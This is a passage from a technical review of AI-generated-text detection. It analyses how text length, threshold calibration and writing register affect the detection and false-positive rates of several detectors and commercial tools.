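Suppose the token values have mean $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$ in human text, and mean $\mu_1$ and standard deviation $\sigma_1$ in AI text. The difference $\mu_1 - \mu_0$ is the per-token separation. If the values were independent, the average of $n$ of them would have a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma$ is $\sigma_0$ for human text and $\sigma_1$ for AI text. But neighbouring tokens are related, so $n$ tokens hold only as much information as $\rho n$ independent ones, with $\rho$ between 0 and 1. The standard deviation of the average is therefore $\sigma/\sqrt{\rho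 n}$.

Let $\alpha$ be the false-positive rate that the user will accept, and let $z_q$ be the point below which a share $q$ of a standard normal distribution lies. For example, $z_{0.99}$ is 2.33 and $z_{0.80}$ is 0.84. If the averages are roughly normal, the threshold has to be

$$\tau = \mu_0 + z_{1-\alpha}\,\frac{\sigma_0}{\sqrt{\rho n}}$$

To catch a share $1-\beta$ of the AI texts, the same threshold must also lie far enough below the AI average:

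$$\tau = \mu_1 - z_{1-\beta}\,\frac{\sigma_1}{\sqrt{\rho n}}$$

Setting the two expressions equal and solving for $n$ gives the minimum length:

$$n^* = \frac{(\sigma_0\,z_{1-\alpha} + \sigma_1\,z_{1-\beta})^2}{\rho\,(\mu_1-\mu_0)^2}$$

Janga and Zhan checked the formula on artificial scores. They set both standard deviations to 1 and the per-token separation to 0.25, and gave neighbouring tokens a correlation of 0.3, which makes $\rho$ about 0.54. For a 1% false-positive rate and an 80% true-positive rate, the formula gives

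$$n^* = \frac{(2.33 + 0.84)^2}{0.54 \times 0.25^2} \approx 298 \text{ tokens}$$

In the simulation, 300 tokens was the shortest tested length that reached 80%. This confirms the algebra but doesn't test real detectors, because the artificial scores were built to satisfy the formula's assumptions.

With the same values, the average AI post of 40 tokens (about 30 words) scores $0.25 \times \sqrt{0.54 \times 40} = 1.16$ standard deviations above the average human post of the same length. The threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above the human average, so the detector catches only the AI posts that score at least 1.17 standard deviations above the AI average, which is about 12% of them. For an article of 600 tokens (about 450 words), the gap between the averages is 4.5 standard deviations, and the detector catches about 98% of AI articles.

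The kind of text changes the per-token separation in the formula. If AI and human tokens differ half as much in one domain as in another, a detector needs four times as much text in the first domain for the same accuracy. The table shows the share of AI texts a detector catches at a 1% false-positive rate, with the other values unchanged.

| Per-token separation | 40-token post | 150-token review | 600-token article | Tokens needed to catch 80% |
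|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 4% | 11% | 47% | about 1,190 |
| 0.25 | 12% | 47% | 98% | about 298 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 98% | nearly 100% | about 75 |

A post with a separation of 0.5 per token is slightly easier to detect than an article fifteen times as long with a separation of 0.125 per token. A detector can therefore do better on posts than on articles if the separation per token is large enough to make up for the shorter length. This may be one reason half of the off-the-shelf detectors that Macko and colleagues tested had a higher AUROC on posts than on news.

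The length needed also depends on how many errors the user will tolerate. With a separation of 0.25, catching 80% of AI texts takes about 184 tokens at a 5% false-positive rate, 298 at 1% and 460 at 0.1%. Moving the threshold cannot make up for a small separation, because it only trades missed AI texts for false positives.

Real human and AI texts can be much harder to tell apart than those in the example. Janga and Zhan applied the formula to the GPT-2 log-likelihood scores of real 200-token passages, where the human and AI averages differ by about one standard deviation. To catch 80% of AI texts at a 5% false-positive rate, the detector would need about 1,100 tokens, or 5.5 times as much text. The example needs only 184 tokens for the same error rates, so the real separation is about 0.4 times as large relative to the noise.

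The figure of 1,100 tokens is an extrapolation, since Janga and Zhan tested nothing longer than 200 tokens. It is also correct only if the per-token separation is the same at every length, and it was not the same in their data. The averages for human and AI text differ by 0.46 at 200 tokens but only 0.13 at 10 tokens. The formula gives about 6,000 tokens instead of 1,100 when applied to the 10-token scores.

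A likely reason is that the scoring model has almost no context for the first few words of a text, so it assigns them low probability whoever wrote them. Later words have more context, which makes the difference between human and machine choices clearer. A longer text would then offer more pieces of evidence and make each piece more informative. If the separation keeps growing beyond 200 tokens, the true requirement is below 1,100 tokens. However, part of the growth in separation could come from a change in domain. News made up a third of the human passages at the shorter lengths but only 2.5% at 200 tokens, because few of the news items were that long.

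### Experiments within one kind of text

The most direct way to measure the effect of length is to shorten the same texts. Gehring and Paaßen (2025), in *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education*, did this with student essays of about 300 words and AI essays by GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3. They ran four detectors on the full essays and on versions cut at the end of a sentence to at most 250, 200, 150, 100 or 50 words. Cutting an essay leaves its author and topic unchanged, so genre cannot explain a drop in accuracy.

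All four detectors got worse as the essays got shorter, in AUROC and in true-positive rate at a 5% false-positive rate. Ghostbuster declined most, losing considerable accuracy below 250 words. A fine-tuned RoBERTa model declined least and was the best of the four below 50 words, though it still performed poorly there. Gehring and Paaßen plot these results as curves without printing the values, so the size of each drop is known only roughly.

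The task was also harder than telling human essays from AI ones. Gehring and Paaßen asked whether the student had contributed enough, and they counted human essays as acceptable even when a language model had corrected or rewritten them. The detectors had to separate these from essays that a model had written from a summary or a task description. Even at full length, their AUROCs were only 0.77 to 0.90. The drop in performance on shorter texts might be different in a plain comparison of human and AI text.

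Cutting texts short can also exaggerate the effect of length. RoBERTa was trained on full essays, so a 50-word fragment contained less evidence and was also unfamiliar input. Training a new detector for each length removes the unfamiliarity.

In *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, Quaremba, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained three detectors on scientific texts from arXiv, an online archive of research papers, separately at each of eleven lengths from 25 to 400 characters. The detectors were a fine-tuned RoBERTa and two linear probes. A linear probe runs a text through a language model (here Llama-3-8B) and computes a score as a weighted sum of the model's internal activations at the last token. One probe averages the scores from the model's separate layers, and the other uses all layers together. The table gives the detectors' AUROCs at six of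 the lengths.

| Characters | Probe, layers averaged | Probe, layers together | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.850 | 0.840 | 0.874 |
| 50 | 0.823 | 0.824 | 0.883 |
| 100 | 0.908 | 0.960 | 0.969 |
| 150 | 0.981 | 0.990 | 0.936 |
| 200 | 0.993 | 0.996 | 0.999 |
| 400 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

All three detectors pass 0.99 by 200 characters, which is about 35 words or just under 50 tokens. But both probes do slightly worse at 50 characters than at 25, and RoBERTa does worse at 150 than at 100. These dips are probably due to chance, since Quaremba and colleagues used only 1,500 training texts and 500 test texts from each collection.

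The results at 25 characters are surprisingly good, because about four words leave little room for a writing style to show. The detectors may instead have learned how the models in this collection tend to begin a scientific text, or some accidental difference in how the human and AI texts were prepared. Social-media posts have no such standard opening, so the lengths in this table may not carry over to them. However, Macko and colleagues trained detectors on short posts and showed that these can contain enough evidence for detection.

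Accuracy also rises with length on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. In *SOGPTSpotter*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested seven detectors on human answers from the site and answers by GPT-4 Turbo, grouped by length from under 50 tokens to over 300. Every detector had a higher F1 score on the longer answers. This is weaker evidence than a test that shortens the same texts, because short answers may also differ from long ones in content, for instance by consisting mostly of code. F1 also rises with the share of AI texts in a group, so the long answers would score higher if a larger share of them came from GPT-4 Turbo.

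Ma and colleagues' own detector, SOGPTSpotter, was the most accurate at every length. It compares an answer with a reference answer that GPT-4 Turbo writes to the same question. Ma and colleagues print two short examples, one human and one AI-generated, that only SOGPTSpotter classified correctly. The question and the reference answer supply evidence that the short text lacks. A detector for social media could in principle use the message that a post replies to in the same way. Even with this context, SOGPTSpotter sometimes mistook short, direct AI answers for human ones.

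Extra text helps only if the detector can process it. The detector SOGPTSpotter is built on BigBird, a language model designed for long inputs. When Ma and colleagues replaced BigBird with BERT, which processes at most 512 tokens, the F1 score fell from 97.6% to 96.3%, and most of the errors were on posts longer than that limit.

### Why the estimates differ so much

Quaremba and colleagues' detectors needed fewer than 50 tokens, while Janga and Zhan estimated that the log-likelihood detector needed about 1,100. The studies' different measures of success do not explain this gap. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.993 corresponds to catching about 97% of AI texts at a 5% false-positive rate, so the detectors that needed less text met a stricter standard than the 80% used for the log-likelihood detector. By Janga and Zhan's fitted values, the log-likelihood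 detector would need about 2,200 tokens to reach an AUROC of 0.993.

The type of detector matters much more, because a detector that gets more evidence from the same words needs fewer of them. A log-likelihood detector uses only the probability of each token, not which word it was. A trained detector can also use the choice of words, their order and the punctuation. Quaremba and colleagues tested both types on the same collection of full-length arXiv texts. Log-likelihood had an AUROC of 0.65, while RoBERTa and both probes scored 1.000. Binoculars, which corrects for how predictable each position is, reached 0.94.

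The trained detectors also had an advantage because they learned from the same kind of text that Quaremba and colleagues tested them on. When RoBERTa instead learned from Reddit posts, Yelp reviews or news, its AUROC on the arXiv texts averaged 0.91, still far above log-likelihood's 0.65. On these full-length texts, most of RoBERTa's gain over log-likelihood came from learning from labelled examples of any kind, and the rest came from learning from the same kind of text.

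Janga and Zhan, by contrast, gave their detector no labelled examples and mixed encyclopedia articles, news and product reviews. They also combined passages from two AI models, one much harder to detect than the other. At 200 tokens, the log-likelihood detector caught 61% of Llama's passages but under 12% of Mistral's. A single minimum length for the mixture is therefore longer than necessary for Llama and too short for Mistral. A minimum length applies only to a particular detector, kind of text, AI model or set of models, and chosen pair of error rates.

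### The lengths of misclassified texts

If short texts contain less evidence, the texts a detector misclassifies should be shorter on average than those it classifies correctly. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) compared the lengths of these two groups for a classifier that uses 30 measurable features of a text, such as its number of paragraphs, variety of words and readability. They trained and tested the classifier on a mixed collection that includes Wikipedia, Reddit and scientific papers. The table covers 10,000 test texts.

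| Text and verdict | Number of texts | Mean words | Median words |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI text, missed | 139 | 177 | 183 |
| AI text, caught | 6,141 | 243 | 198 |
| Human text, flagged | 2,753 | 221 | 171 |
| Human text, cleared | 967 | 421 | 212 |

Missed AI texts and wrongly flagged human texts were both shorter on average than correctly classified texts. The most common length was 14 words for the missed AI texts and 34 words for the flagged human texts. But the medians differ much less than the means, so much of the difference in average length comes from some very long texts that were classified correctly.

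The classifier was also biased towards the AI label, flagging 2,753 of 3,720 human texts (74%). If it simply tended to label short texts as AI-generated, the human texts it flagged would be shorter than those it cleared, which they are. But the AI texts it missed would be longer than those it caught, and they are also shorter. The pattern therefore fits a lack of evidence in short texts better than a simple bias, although the result for missed AI texts is based on only 139 cases and a 15-word difference between the medians.

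The number of paragraphs influenced the classifier more than any other feature. Human texts it cleared had a median of 17 paragraphs, while human texts it flagged had a median of 1, as did the AI texts it caught. Short texts usually have few paragraphs, so the classifier may have flagged many short human texts for their layout rather than their length. Pudasaini and colleagues sensibly recommend a minimum text length, but their data cannot show how many of the errors it would prevent.

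## What happens to the false-positive rate on short texts?

The false-positive rate on short texts can rise or fall, depending on how a detector's scores change with length. A detector whose threshold gives a 1% false-positive rate on articles may flag more than a quarter of human-written posts, or it may flag almost none of them and miss nearly all AI-generated posts. Setting a separate threshold for each length corrects the false-positive rate, but short texts are still harder to classify because they contain less evidence.

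### Why a long-text threshold flags short human texts

An average of a few values varies more than an average of many. For example, ten coin tosses give 70% heads far more often than a thousand tosses do. Everyone's writing contains runs of predictable words. The rest of an article dilutes such a run, but in a post the run may be most of the text and can push the score above the threshold.

Janga and Zhan calculated the size of this effect for detectors that average one value per token. As before, human tokens have mean $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$, and $\rho$ allows for the dependence between neighbouring tokens. The threshold that gives a false-positive rate of $\alpha$ on texts of $n_0$ tokens is

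$$\tau = \mu_0 + z_{1-\alpha}\,\frac{\sigma_0}{\sqrt{\rho n_0}}$$

Human texts of $n$ tokens have the same average score, but a standard deviation of $\sigma_0/\sqrt{\rho n}$. Dividing $\tau - \mu_0$ by this standard deviation shows that the threshold is now $z_{1-\alpha}\sqrt{n/n_0}$ standard deviations above the human average. If $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $x$, the false-positive rate becomes

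$$\text{FPR}(n) = 1 - \Phi\left(z_{1-\alpha}\sqrt{n/n_0}\right)$$

Both $\sigma_0$ and $\rho$ cancel out, so the result depends only on the original rate and the ratio of the two lengths. A threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate is 2.33 standard deviations above the human average. At a quarter of the length, the standard deviation doubles, so the same threshold is only 1.16 standard deviations above the average, and 12.2% of human texts exceed it.

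| Rate at full length | Half the length | A quarter | A twentieth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.2% | 20.5% | 36% |
| 1% | 5.0% | 12.2% | 30% |
| 0.1% | 1.4% | 6.1% | 24% |

As texts get shorter, the false-positive rate grows by the largest factor at strict thresholds. When texts are a quarter as long, a 5% rate grows about fourfold and a 0.1% rate about sixtyfold. A threshold that flags 1% of 600-token human articles would flag 27% of 40-token human posts.

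Janga and Zhan checked the formula on artificial scores, with a threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate at 200 tokens. At 10 tokens, the detector flagged 29.5% of the human texts, close to the predicted 30.1%. The share of AI texts it caught changed much less, from 61% at 200 tokens to 52.5% at 10, so a developer who tested it only on AI texts would hardly notice the rise in false positives.

### When short human texts score lower

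The formula assumes that human texts have the same average score at every length. Log-likelihood scores do not, because the scoring model has little context for a text's first words. In Janga and Zhan's data, the average for human passages is −3.46 at 200 tokens but −5.48 at 10 tokens. Let $d$ be the drop in the human average from $n_0$ to $n$ tokens, divided by the standard deviation of human scores at $n$ tokens. The false-positive rate is then

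$$\text{FPR}(n) = 1 - \Phi\left(d + z_{1-\alpha}\sqrt{n/n_0}\right)$$

When short human texts score lower, $d$ is positive and reduces the false-positive rate. It can outweigh the effect of the wider spread.

A log-likelihood threshold of about −2.77 gives a 5% false-positive rate at 200 tokens. Human passages of 10 tokens have a standard deviation of 1.37, which puts this threshold about two standard deviations above their average, so the detector wrongly flags between 2% and 3% of them. But AI passages of 10 tokens also score low, with an average of −5.35 and a standard deviation of 1.15, so the detector catches only about 1% of them.

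### Three detectors at 10 to 200 tokens

Both patterns appeared when Janga and Zhan tested the zero-shot detectors log-likelihood, log-rank and Binoculars on real passages. Log-rank uses each token's position in the scoring model's ranking of possible next tokens instead of the token's probability. The human passages came from Wikipedia, news and Amazon reviews, and the AI passages came from Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Janga and Zhan cut every passage to its first 10, 20, 30, 50, 100 or 200 tokens.

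They first set one threshold per detector, chosen to give a 5% false-positive rate at 200 tokens, and applied it at every length. They then set a separate threshold for each length, chosen to give a 5% false-positive rate at that length. The table shows the false-positive rates with the single threshold and the true-positive rates with the separate ones.

| Tokens | FPR, log-likelihood | FPR, log-rank | FPR, Binoculars | TPR, log-likelihood | TPR, log-rank | TPR, Binoculars |
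|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.7% | 29.4% | 3.7% | 2.9% | 10.5% |
| 20 | 1.3% | 1.8% | 24.0% | 5.1% | 4.6% | 13.0% |
| 30 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 21.9% | 9.7% | 7.4% | 15.7% |
| 50 | 3.5% | 3.3% | 16.7% | 9.7% | 9.4% | 21.6% |
| 100 | 3.4% | 3.0% | 19.1% | 20.8% | 21.1% | 29.3% |
| 200 | 5.8% | 5.4% | 6.8% | 36.3% | 37.0% | 59.1% |

The average Binoculars score for human text is the same at every length, so no shift in the average offsets the wider spread of scores on short passages. At 10 tokens, the detector flags 29.4% of human passages. The simple formula predicts 36%, apparently because it overestimates how quickly the spread grows as passages get shorter.

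The false-positive rate rises from 6.8% at 200 tokens to 19.1% at 100, more than the formula predicts. This may be partly because the 200-token passages used to set the threshold include far less news than the shorter ones.

Threshold drift may also help explain why Binoculars flagged a far larger share of the human Reddit comments in the audit by Dutta and colleagues than of the learners' essays that Hans and colleagues tested. Comments differ from essays in more than length, so drift may not be the only cause.

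Even with a correct threshold at each length, the detectors miss most short AI passages. The best result is 59%, for Binoculars at 200 tokens. At 10 tokens, log-likelihood and log-rank catch less AI text than flagging 5% of passages at random would.

### A separate threshold for each length

The separate thresholds in this experiment came from conformal calibration, a way of choosing a threshold by ranking the scores of known human texts. Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Bounding False Positives*, introduced the method to AI-text detection. It has four steps:

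1. Collect $m$ human texts from the same source as the texts the detector will judge, and of about the same length.
2. Run the detector on them and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. For a false-positive rate of $\alpha$, multiply $1-\alpha$ by $m+1$ and round up. The score at that position is the threshold.
4. Flag every new text that scores above the threshold.

With 999 human posts and a 1% target false-positive rate, the threshold is the 990th-lowest score. A new human post is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, and the detector flags it only if it lands in the top ten. The chance of a false positive is therefore at most 1%.

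This guarantee requires the new text and the calibration texts to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of their scores is equally likely. It doesn't require the scores to follow a normal distribution, which is useful for Binoculars because its scores are skewed. When Janga and Zhan fitted a normal curve to these scores and aimed for a 5% false-positive rate, the actual rate was only 1.1% to 3.2%. Their threshold was stricter than intended, so it missed AI text that a true 5% threshold would have caught.

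Zhu and colleagues, who were mainly concerned with missed AI text, grouped texts by length and calibrated a separate threshold for each group. In their data, longer texts had more AI-like scores, so a single threshold high enough to avoid flagging long human texts was too high to catch many short AI texts. With separate thresholds, the share of AI texts that Binoculars caught at a 0.5% false-positive rate rose from 74% to 84% on RealDet, a collection they built from 15 domains, and from 24% to 73% on MAGE, another collection.

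These gains come from replacing a single threshold that was too strict at some lengths and too lenient at others. Calibrating the threshold for each length band doesn't change the order of the scores within that band, so the detector is no better at telling a short human text from a short AI text.

When texts are short, each threshold must cover only a narrow band of lengths. Janga and Zhan gave all passages of 10 to 100 tokens one threshold, to imitate the default band width of Zhu and colleagues. Binoculars then flagged 10.6% of human passages at 10 tokens and 1.4% at 100. When each length had its own threshold, every detector's false-positive rate at every length averaged between 4.9% and 5.1% over 300 random splits of the documents into calibration and test sets.

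The drawback of narrow bands is that each needs its own calibration texts. A 1% threshold needs at least 99 human texts, and with so few it is unreliable. In Janga and Zhan's simulations with 100 calibration texts, the false-positive rate averaged close to 1%, but the rates for individual calibration sets ranged from 0.02% to 3.7% in the central 95% of cases. With 1,000 texts, the range was 0.5% to 1.8%. The conformal guarantee applies to the average over possible calibration sets, so a website, which has only one set, can have a rate above or below that average.

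Calibration texts also have to be of the same kind as the new texts. When Zhu and colleagues calibrated Binoculars on a single domain, such as BBC news or paper abstracts, and tested it on other collections, the false-positive rate was higher than with a varied calibration set. Even with a varied set, the rate can differ between domains. In Janga and Zhan's experiment, the overall rate was correct, but the rates for encyclopedia articles and news were very different.

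*Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a related tool that statistically tests the hypothesis that a person wrote the text. Users choose a domain, such as law or finance, and a false-positive rate, which is 5% by default. As Janga and Zhan note, the work leaves out texts of 20 words or fewer and doesn't examine the effect of length. A tool like this may therefore have the chosen false-positive rate across a whole domain but a different rate on its shortest texts.

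### Returning no verdict

If a calibrated detector catches only one AI post in ten, a "human" verdict means little, because the other nine get it too. The detector can instead abstain, reporting that the text is too short to judge. Janga and Zhan proposed a rule that sets, for each length band, whether the detector should abstain.

They ran the calibrated detector on known AI texts from the band and computed a 95% confidence interval for its true-positive rate. If the upper end of the interval was below a chosen minimum, the detector abstained on every text in the band. The decision to abstain does not depend on the score of the text being checked, so it does not affect the false-positive guarantee for the bands where the detector still gives verdicts.

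| Minimum true-positive rate | Where the detectors still give a verdict |
|---|---|
| 30% | all three, at 200 tokens only |
| 50% | Binoculars, at 200 tokens only |
| 80% | nowhere |

The rule is lenient because it compares the minimum with the upper end of the interval. A developer with few AI texts would get a wide interval, and the detector could then give verdicts at lengths where it performs badly. If the rule used the lower end, the detector would instead abstain when there was too little test data. Either way, the estimate applies only to the AI models in the validation set, and another model's text may be much harder to detect.

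### Short texts and trained detectors

A trained detector may also flag short human texts because it has learned that short texts are usually AI-generated. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (Ozaman, 2026) found this in Kazakh. Ozaman fine-tuned mDeBERTa, a multilingual language model, to distinguish human texts from the output of four AI models. The human texts were encyclopedia, news, web and educational passages published before ChatGPT's release, nearly all of them 120 to 320 words long.

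The detector ranked AI texts above human ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.998. But at its default threshold of 0.5, it flagged 7.6% of the human passages as AI-generated, and 24.4% when Ozaman cut passages to their first 50 words. In the benchmark, 18.5% of AI passages but only 0.5% of human ones were shorter than 120 words, so shortness was a clue to AI authorship. When Ozaman added training texts from two Kazakh-built models, one of which usually wrote fewer than 120 words, the detector flagged 82.2% of the 50-word human excerpts. This increase supports the explanation that the detector relied on shortness, although the added texts also differed in other ways.

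Ozaman then changed the detector step by step, and each row of the table keeps the changes in the rows above it. One change was to train the detector on texts in both the Cyrillic and Latin alphabets, because Kazakhstan is moving from Cyrillic to Latin. For length-matched training, Ozaman cut half of the human training passages to lengths typical of the AI passages, and also cut some human and AI passages to between 40 and 120 words. It calibrated the length-specific thresholds on human passages cut to 50 or 100 words.

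| Detector | FPR, full passages | FPR, 50 words | TPR, full passages | TPR, 50 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default threshold | 7.6% | 24.4% | 100.0% | 99.5% |
| Threshold calibrated on full human passages | 0.8% | 1.0% | 98.8% | 67.5% |
| Training on both alphabets | 0.8% | 5.6% | 99.7% | 95.7% |
| Length-matched training | 1.9% | 3.6% | 99.8% | 94.2% |
| Length-specific thresholds | 1.9% | 1.3% | 98.7% | 67.3% |

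The last two changes together cut the false-positive rate on 50-word texts from 5.6% to 1.3%, but they lowered the share of AI excerpts caught from 96% to 67%. Almost all of that drop came with the length-specific thresholds. On full-length AI passages, these thresholds lowered detection only slightly for the four models in the training data. The drop was larger, from 69% to 61%, for Sherkala, the Kazakh-built model that wrote the shortest texts.

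Length-matched training helped most when the threshold stayed at 0.5, cutting the false-positive rate on 50-word texts from 26.9% to 13.2%. It made little difference once the thresholds were length-specific. With those thresholds but no length-matched training, the detector flagged 1.5% of the human excerpts and 79% of the AI ones, which is at least as good as the result in the last row of the table.

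The low false-positive rates are uncertain. Ozaman set the thresholds on only 391 human passages, so a 1% threshold depends on the few highest scores. The 1.3% in the last row has a 95% confidence interval of 0.3% to 3.6%. Ozaman also developed the changes on earlier versions of the benchmark that used the same human test passages. However, the false-positive rate on 50-word texts was also 1.3% on separate development passages.

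Detectors trained on English performed much worse on Kazakh, and the effect of length varied by detector. Fakespot flagged 25.5% of full human-written passages as AI-generated and 87.6% of 50-word excerpts, while TMR flagged 81.4% of full passages and 14.2% of excerpts. Shorter texts don't always produce more false positives, so a developer has to measure the rate at each length.

### Minimum lengths in commercial detectors

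Many commercial detectors avoid the worst cases by not scoring short texts. Turnitin's *File requirements for an AI writing report* sets a minimum of 300 words of continuous prose. Turnitin doubled the minimum from 150 words in May 2023 because accuracy rises with length, according to THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* (2023). Below the minimum, the report shows two dashes instead of a percentage, according to UW-Superior's *Canvas* guide.

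Copyleaks requires at least 350 characters, or about 65 words. Its *Three scan types* tells users that a blank AI score means the text was "not measured", so they should not take it as a sign of human authorship. Originality.ai requires at least 100 words on its website but has no minimum for its API. *Minimum Word Counts For Scans* warns that accuracy is lower below 100 words, which matters for social-media platforms because they would probably use the API.

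Pangram has changed its minimum word count more than once. *Why does Pangram have a minimum word count?* (Masrour, 2025) gave it as 50 words. It was 75 in January 2026 (Emi, Thai and colleagues, 2026, *Pangram 3.1*) and returned to 50 in February, when *Introducing Pangram 3.2* (Thai, 2026) cited greater confidence on posts of 50 to 75 words. *Introducing Pangram 3.2* also reported 17% fewer missed detections on short AI-written social-media posts at the same false-positive rate, but gave no absolute rates. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026) keeps the same input rules and still recommends the detector for long-form writing in complete sentences.

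GPTZero tells users that accuracy increases with the amount of text, but its page on the classifier's limitations gives no minimum length. MSPoweruser's *GPTZero Review* gives a minimum of 250 characters, or about 50 words, the same figure that *Testing of detection tools for AI-generated text* listed in 2023.

These limits exclude most social-media posts. Posts in MultiSocial, for example, average 13 words. None of the companies gives a false-positive rate for texts just above its limit, so users cannot tell whether a verdict on a 60-word post is as reliable as one on a 600-word article.

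Masrour uses the word "delve" to explain why context is needed. The word is nearly 15 times as common in AI writing as in human writing in Pangram's data, but a post that contains it can still be more likely to be human if few posts are AI-generated. Suppose only 5% of posts are AI-generated, so that there are 19 human posts for every AI post. If an AI post is 15 times as likely to contain "delve", there will be 19 human posts with the word for every 15 AI posts.

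### How often a flag is right

Suppose a platform checks a million texts, of which 50,000 are AI-generated and 950,000 are human-written. A detector with a 1% false-positive rate will wrongly flag 9,500 of the human texts, however many AI texts it catches.

The table below uses the earlier example of a 600-token article and a 40-token post, with a per-token separation of 0.25. The last row shows the effect of using the article threshold on posts.

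| Texts and threshold | FPR | TPR | AI texts flagged | Human texts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles, article threshold | 1% | 98.5% | 49,250 | 9,500 | 84% |
| Posts, post threshold | 1% | 12% | 6,000 | 9,500 | 39% |
| Posts, article threshold | 27% | 71% | about 35,600 | about 260,000 | 12% |

Calibrating the threshold for posts prevents about 250,000 false positives, but most of the remaining flags are still wrong. The detector produces as many false positives as it does on articles but catches far fewer AI texts. A platform that wants more of its flags to be right needs a lower false-positive rate or a detector that gets more evidence from each post.

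Ozaman made the same calculation for Kazakh, again with 5% of texts AI-generated. On full passages, only 6.9% of the texts Fakespot flagged would be AI-generated. For Ozaman's final detector, which combines the trained classifier with Binoculars, the figure is 82.9%, or 62% if its true false-positive rate is at the upper end of the confidence interval. On 50-word excerpts, the final detector flagged 1.0% of human texts and 41% of AI texts, so about 68% of the texts it flagged would be AI-generated.

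Some commercial detectors have reported false-positive rates far below 1%. *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) gives a rate of 0.0041%, which would mean about 39 false accusations among the 950,000 human texts. At that rate, over 99% of flags would be right even if the detector caught only 12% of AI posts. However, according to eesel AI's *Pangram 4 review*, the figure comes from a million samples of English web text, and the rate on short posts could be quite different.

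## Does formal writing itself make AI text easier to detect?

Formal writing does not by itself make AI text easier to detect. At equal length, some detectors catch more AI text in formal writing and others catch more in informal writing. The belief that formality helps probably comes largely from comparing articles with posts, which are both less formal and shorter.

### Arguments in both directions

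The main argument that formal writing makes AI text easier to detect is that informal human writing varies more. Journalists follow a house style and editors smooth out their habits, whereas social-media posts range from full sentences to lower-case fragments. A detector's scores for human posts would then vary widely, so the threshold for labelling text as AI-generated would have to be high to avoid flagging them.

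Janga and Zhan's length formula leaves this out, because it gives all human texts the same underlying average. Suppose instead that each writer has a personal average, and that these averages have a standard deviation of $s$. The variance of human scores for texts of $n$ tokens is then

$$s^2 + \frac{\sigma_0^2}{\rho n}$$

More text shrinks the second term but not the first. Suppose articles and posts are both 400 tokens long, with the values from the earlier example (a per-token separation of 0.25, a standard deviation of 1 and $\rho$ = 0.54). If $s$ is 0.05 for journalists and 0.15 for people who post online, which are invented figures, and all AI texts share one average, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate catches 78% of AI articles but under 3% of AI posts. Longer posts would not help, because the threshold would stay at least 2.33 × 0.15 = 0.35 above the human average, and the AI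 average is only 0.25 above it.

The opposing argument is that AI imitates casual writing less accurately than formal writing. Most chatbots are instruction-tuned, meaning their developers trained them further to follow requests, and such models tend to write formally whatever the task. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that essays written with language models had half as many pronouns as essays people wrote themselves, 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives. All three changes raise the score on Heylighen and Dewaele's measure of formality. Even when the models made only minimal edits, they cut pronouns by 31% to 56%, whereas people revising an essay typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%. If this tendency to write formally doubled the separation on posts to 0.5, the detector in the example would catch about 96% of AI posts, despite the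 variety among human writers.

The same drift makes AI text more like formal human writing, so detectors may wrongly flag formal writers more often. Formal genres also have conventions that make the next word easier to predict, and a scoring model's pretraining data may include a lot of similar text.

However, formal human writing is varied. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) measured the variety of grammatical constructions and word types in English news and in AI text. Human news writing stayed equally varied over time, while newer instruction-tuned models wrote less varied text than either people or earlier models. AI news may therefore stand out because it is less varied, even though its register is right.

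Readers also seem to associate noun-heavy prose with machines. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of passages of about 100 words, one written by a human and one by GPT-4o. People who got no feedback were right more often when the AI passage was more "static", meaning it had more nouns and fewer verbs than the human one. This had no significant effect among people who were told the answer after each pair, and they were more accurate overall (65% against 55%). People may therefore start out expecting AI text to be noun-heavy, then rely on that expectation less once they see the answers.

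### Biber's features and dimensions

Testing these arguments requires a measure of register. The most widely used one comes from Biber's 1988 study of speech and writing. Biber counted 67 features of grammar and vocabulary, such as contractions, past-tense verbs and passives, in texts from 23 registers. He found six main groups of features whose frequencies vary together, and called these groups dimensions. A text's score on a dimension is a weighted sum of its feature frequencies.

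| Dimension | One end | Other end | Features that matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Involved | Informational | contractions, "you" and present tense against nouns, prepositions and long words |
| 2 | Narrative | Non-narrative | past tense and third-person pronouns |
| 3 | Explicit reference | Situation-dependent reference | relative clauses and nominalisations against adverbs of time and place |
| 4 | Openly persuasive | Neutral | infinitives, "must" and "if" clauses |
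| 5 | Abstract | Non-abstract | passives and linking words like "however" |
| 6 | Elaborated on the spot | Integrated | "that" clauses after verbs, and demonstratives |

The invented post about bus fares ("whos even riding this thing") is involved because it contains a present-tense question and a contraction without an apostrophe. It is also situation-dependent because its "AGAIN" depends on the reader knowing about earlier increases. The article's opening sentence is informational because it is full of nouns and prepositions. The first of the six dimensions is the closest to formality, though none of them is formality itself.

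### AI text in five registers at equal length

*How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues, 2026) is the best test so far with length held fixed. The researchers had seven open models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Apertus families write texts in five registers. The prompts described the situation but didn't quote the original text. A news prompt, for example, gave a one-sentence summary of a BBC article, and a conversation prompt gave details about the speakers and their topics. The researchers cut every text, human or AI, at the end of a sentence after 400 to 440 tokens.

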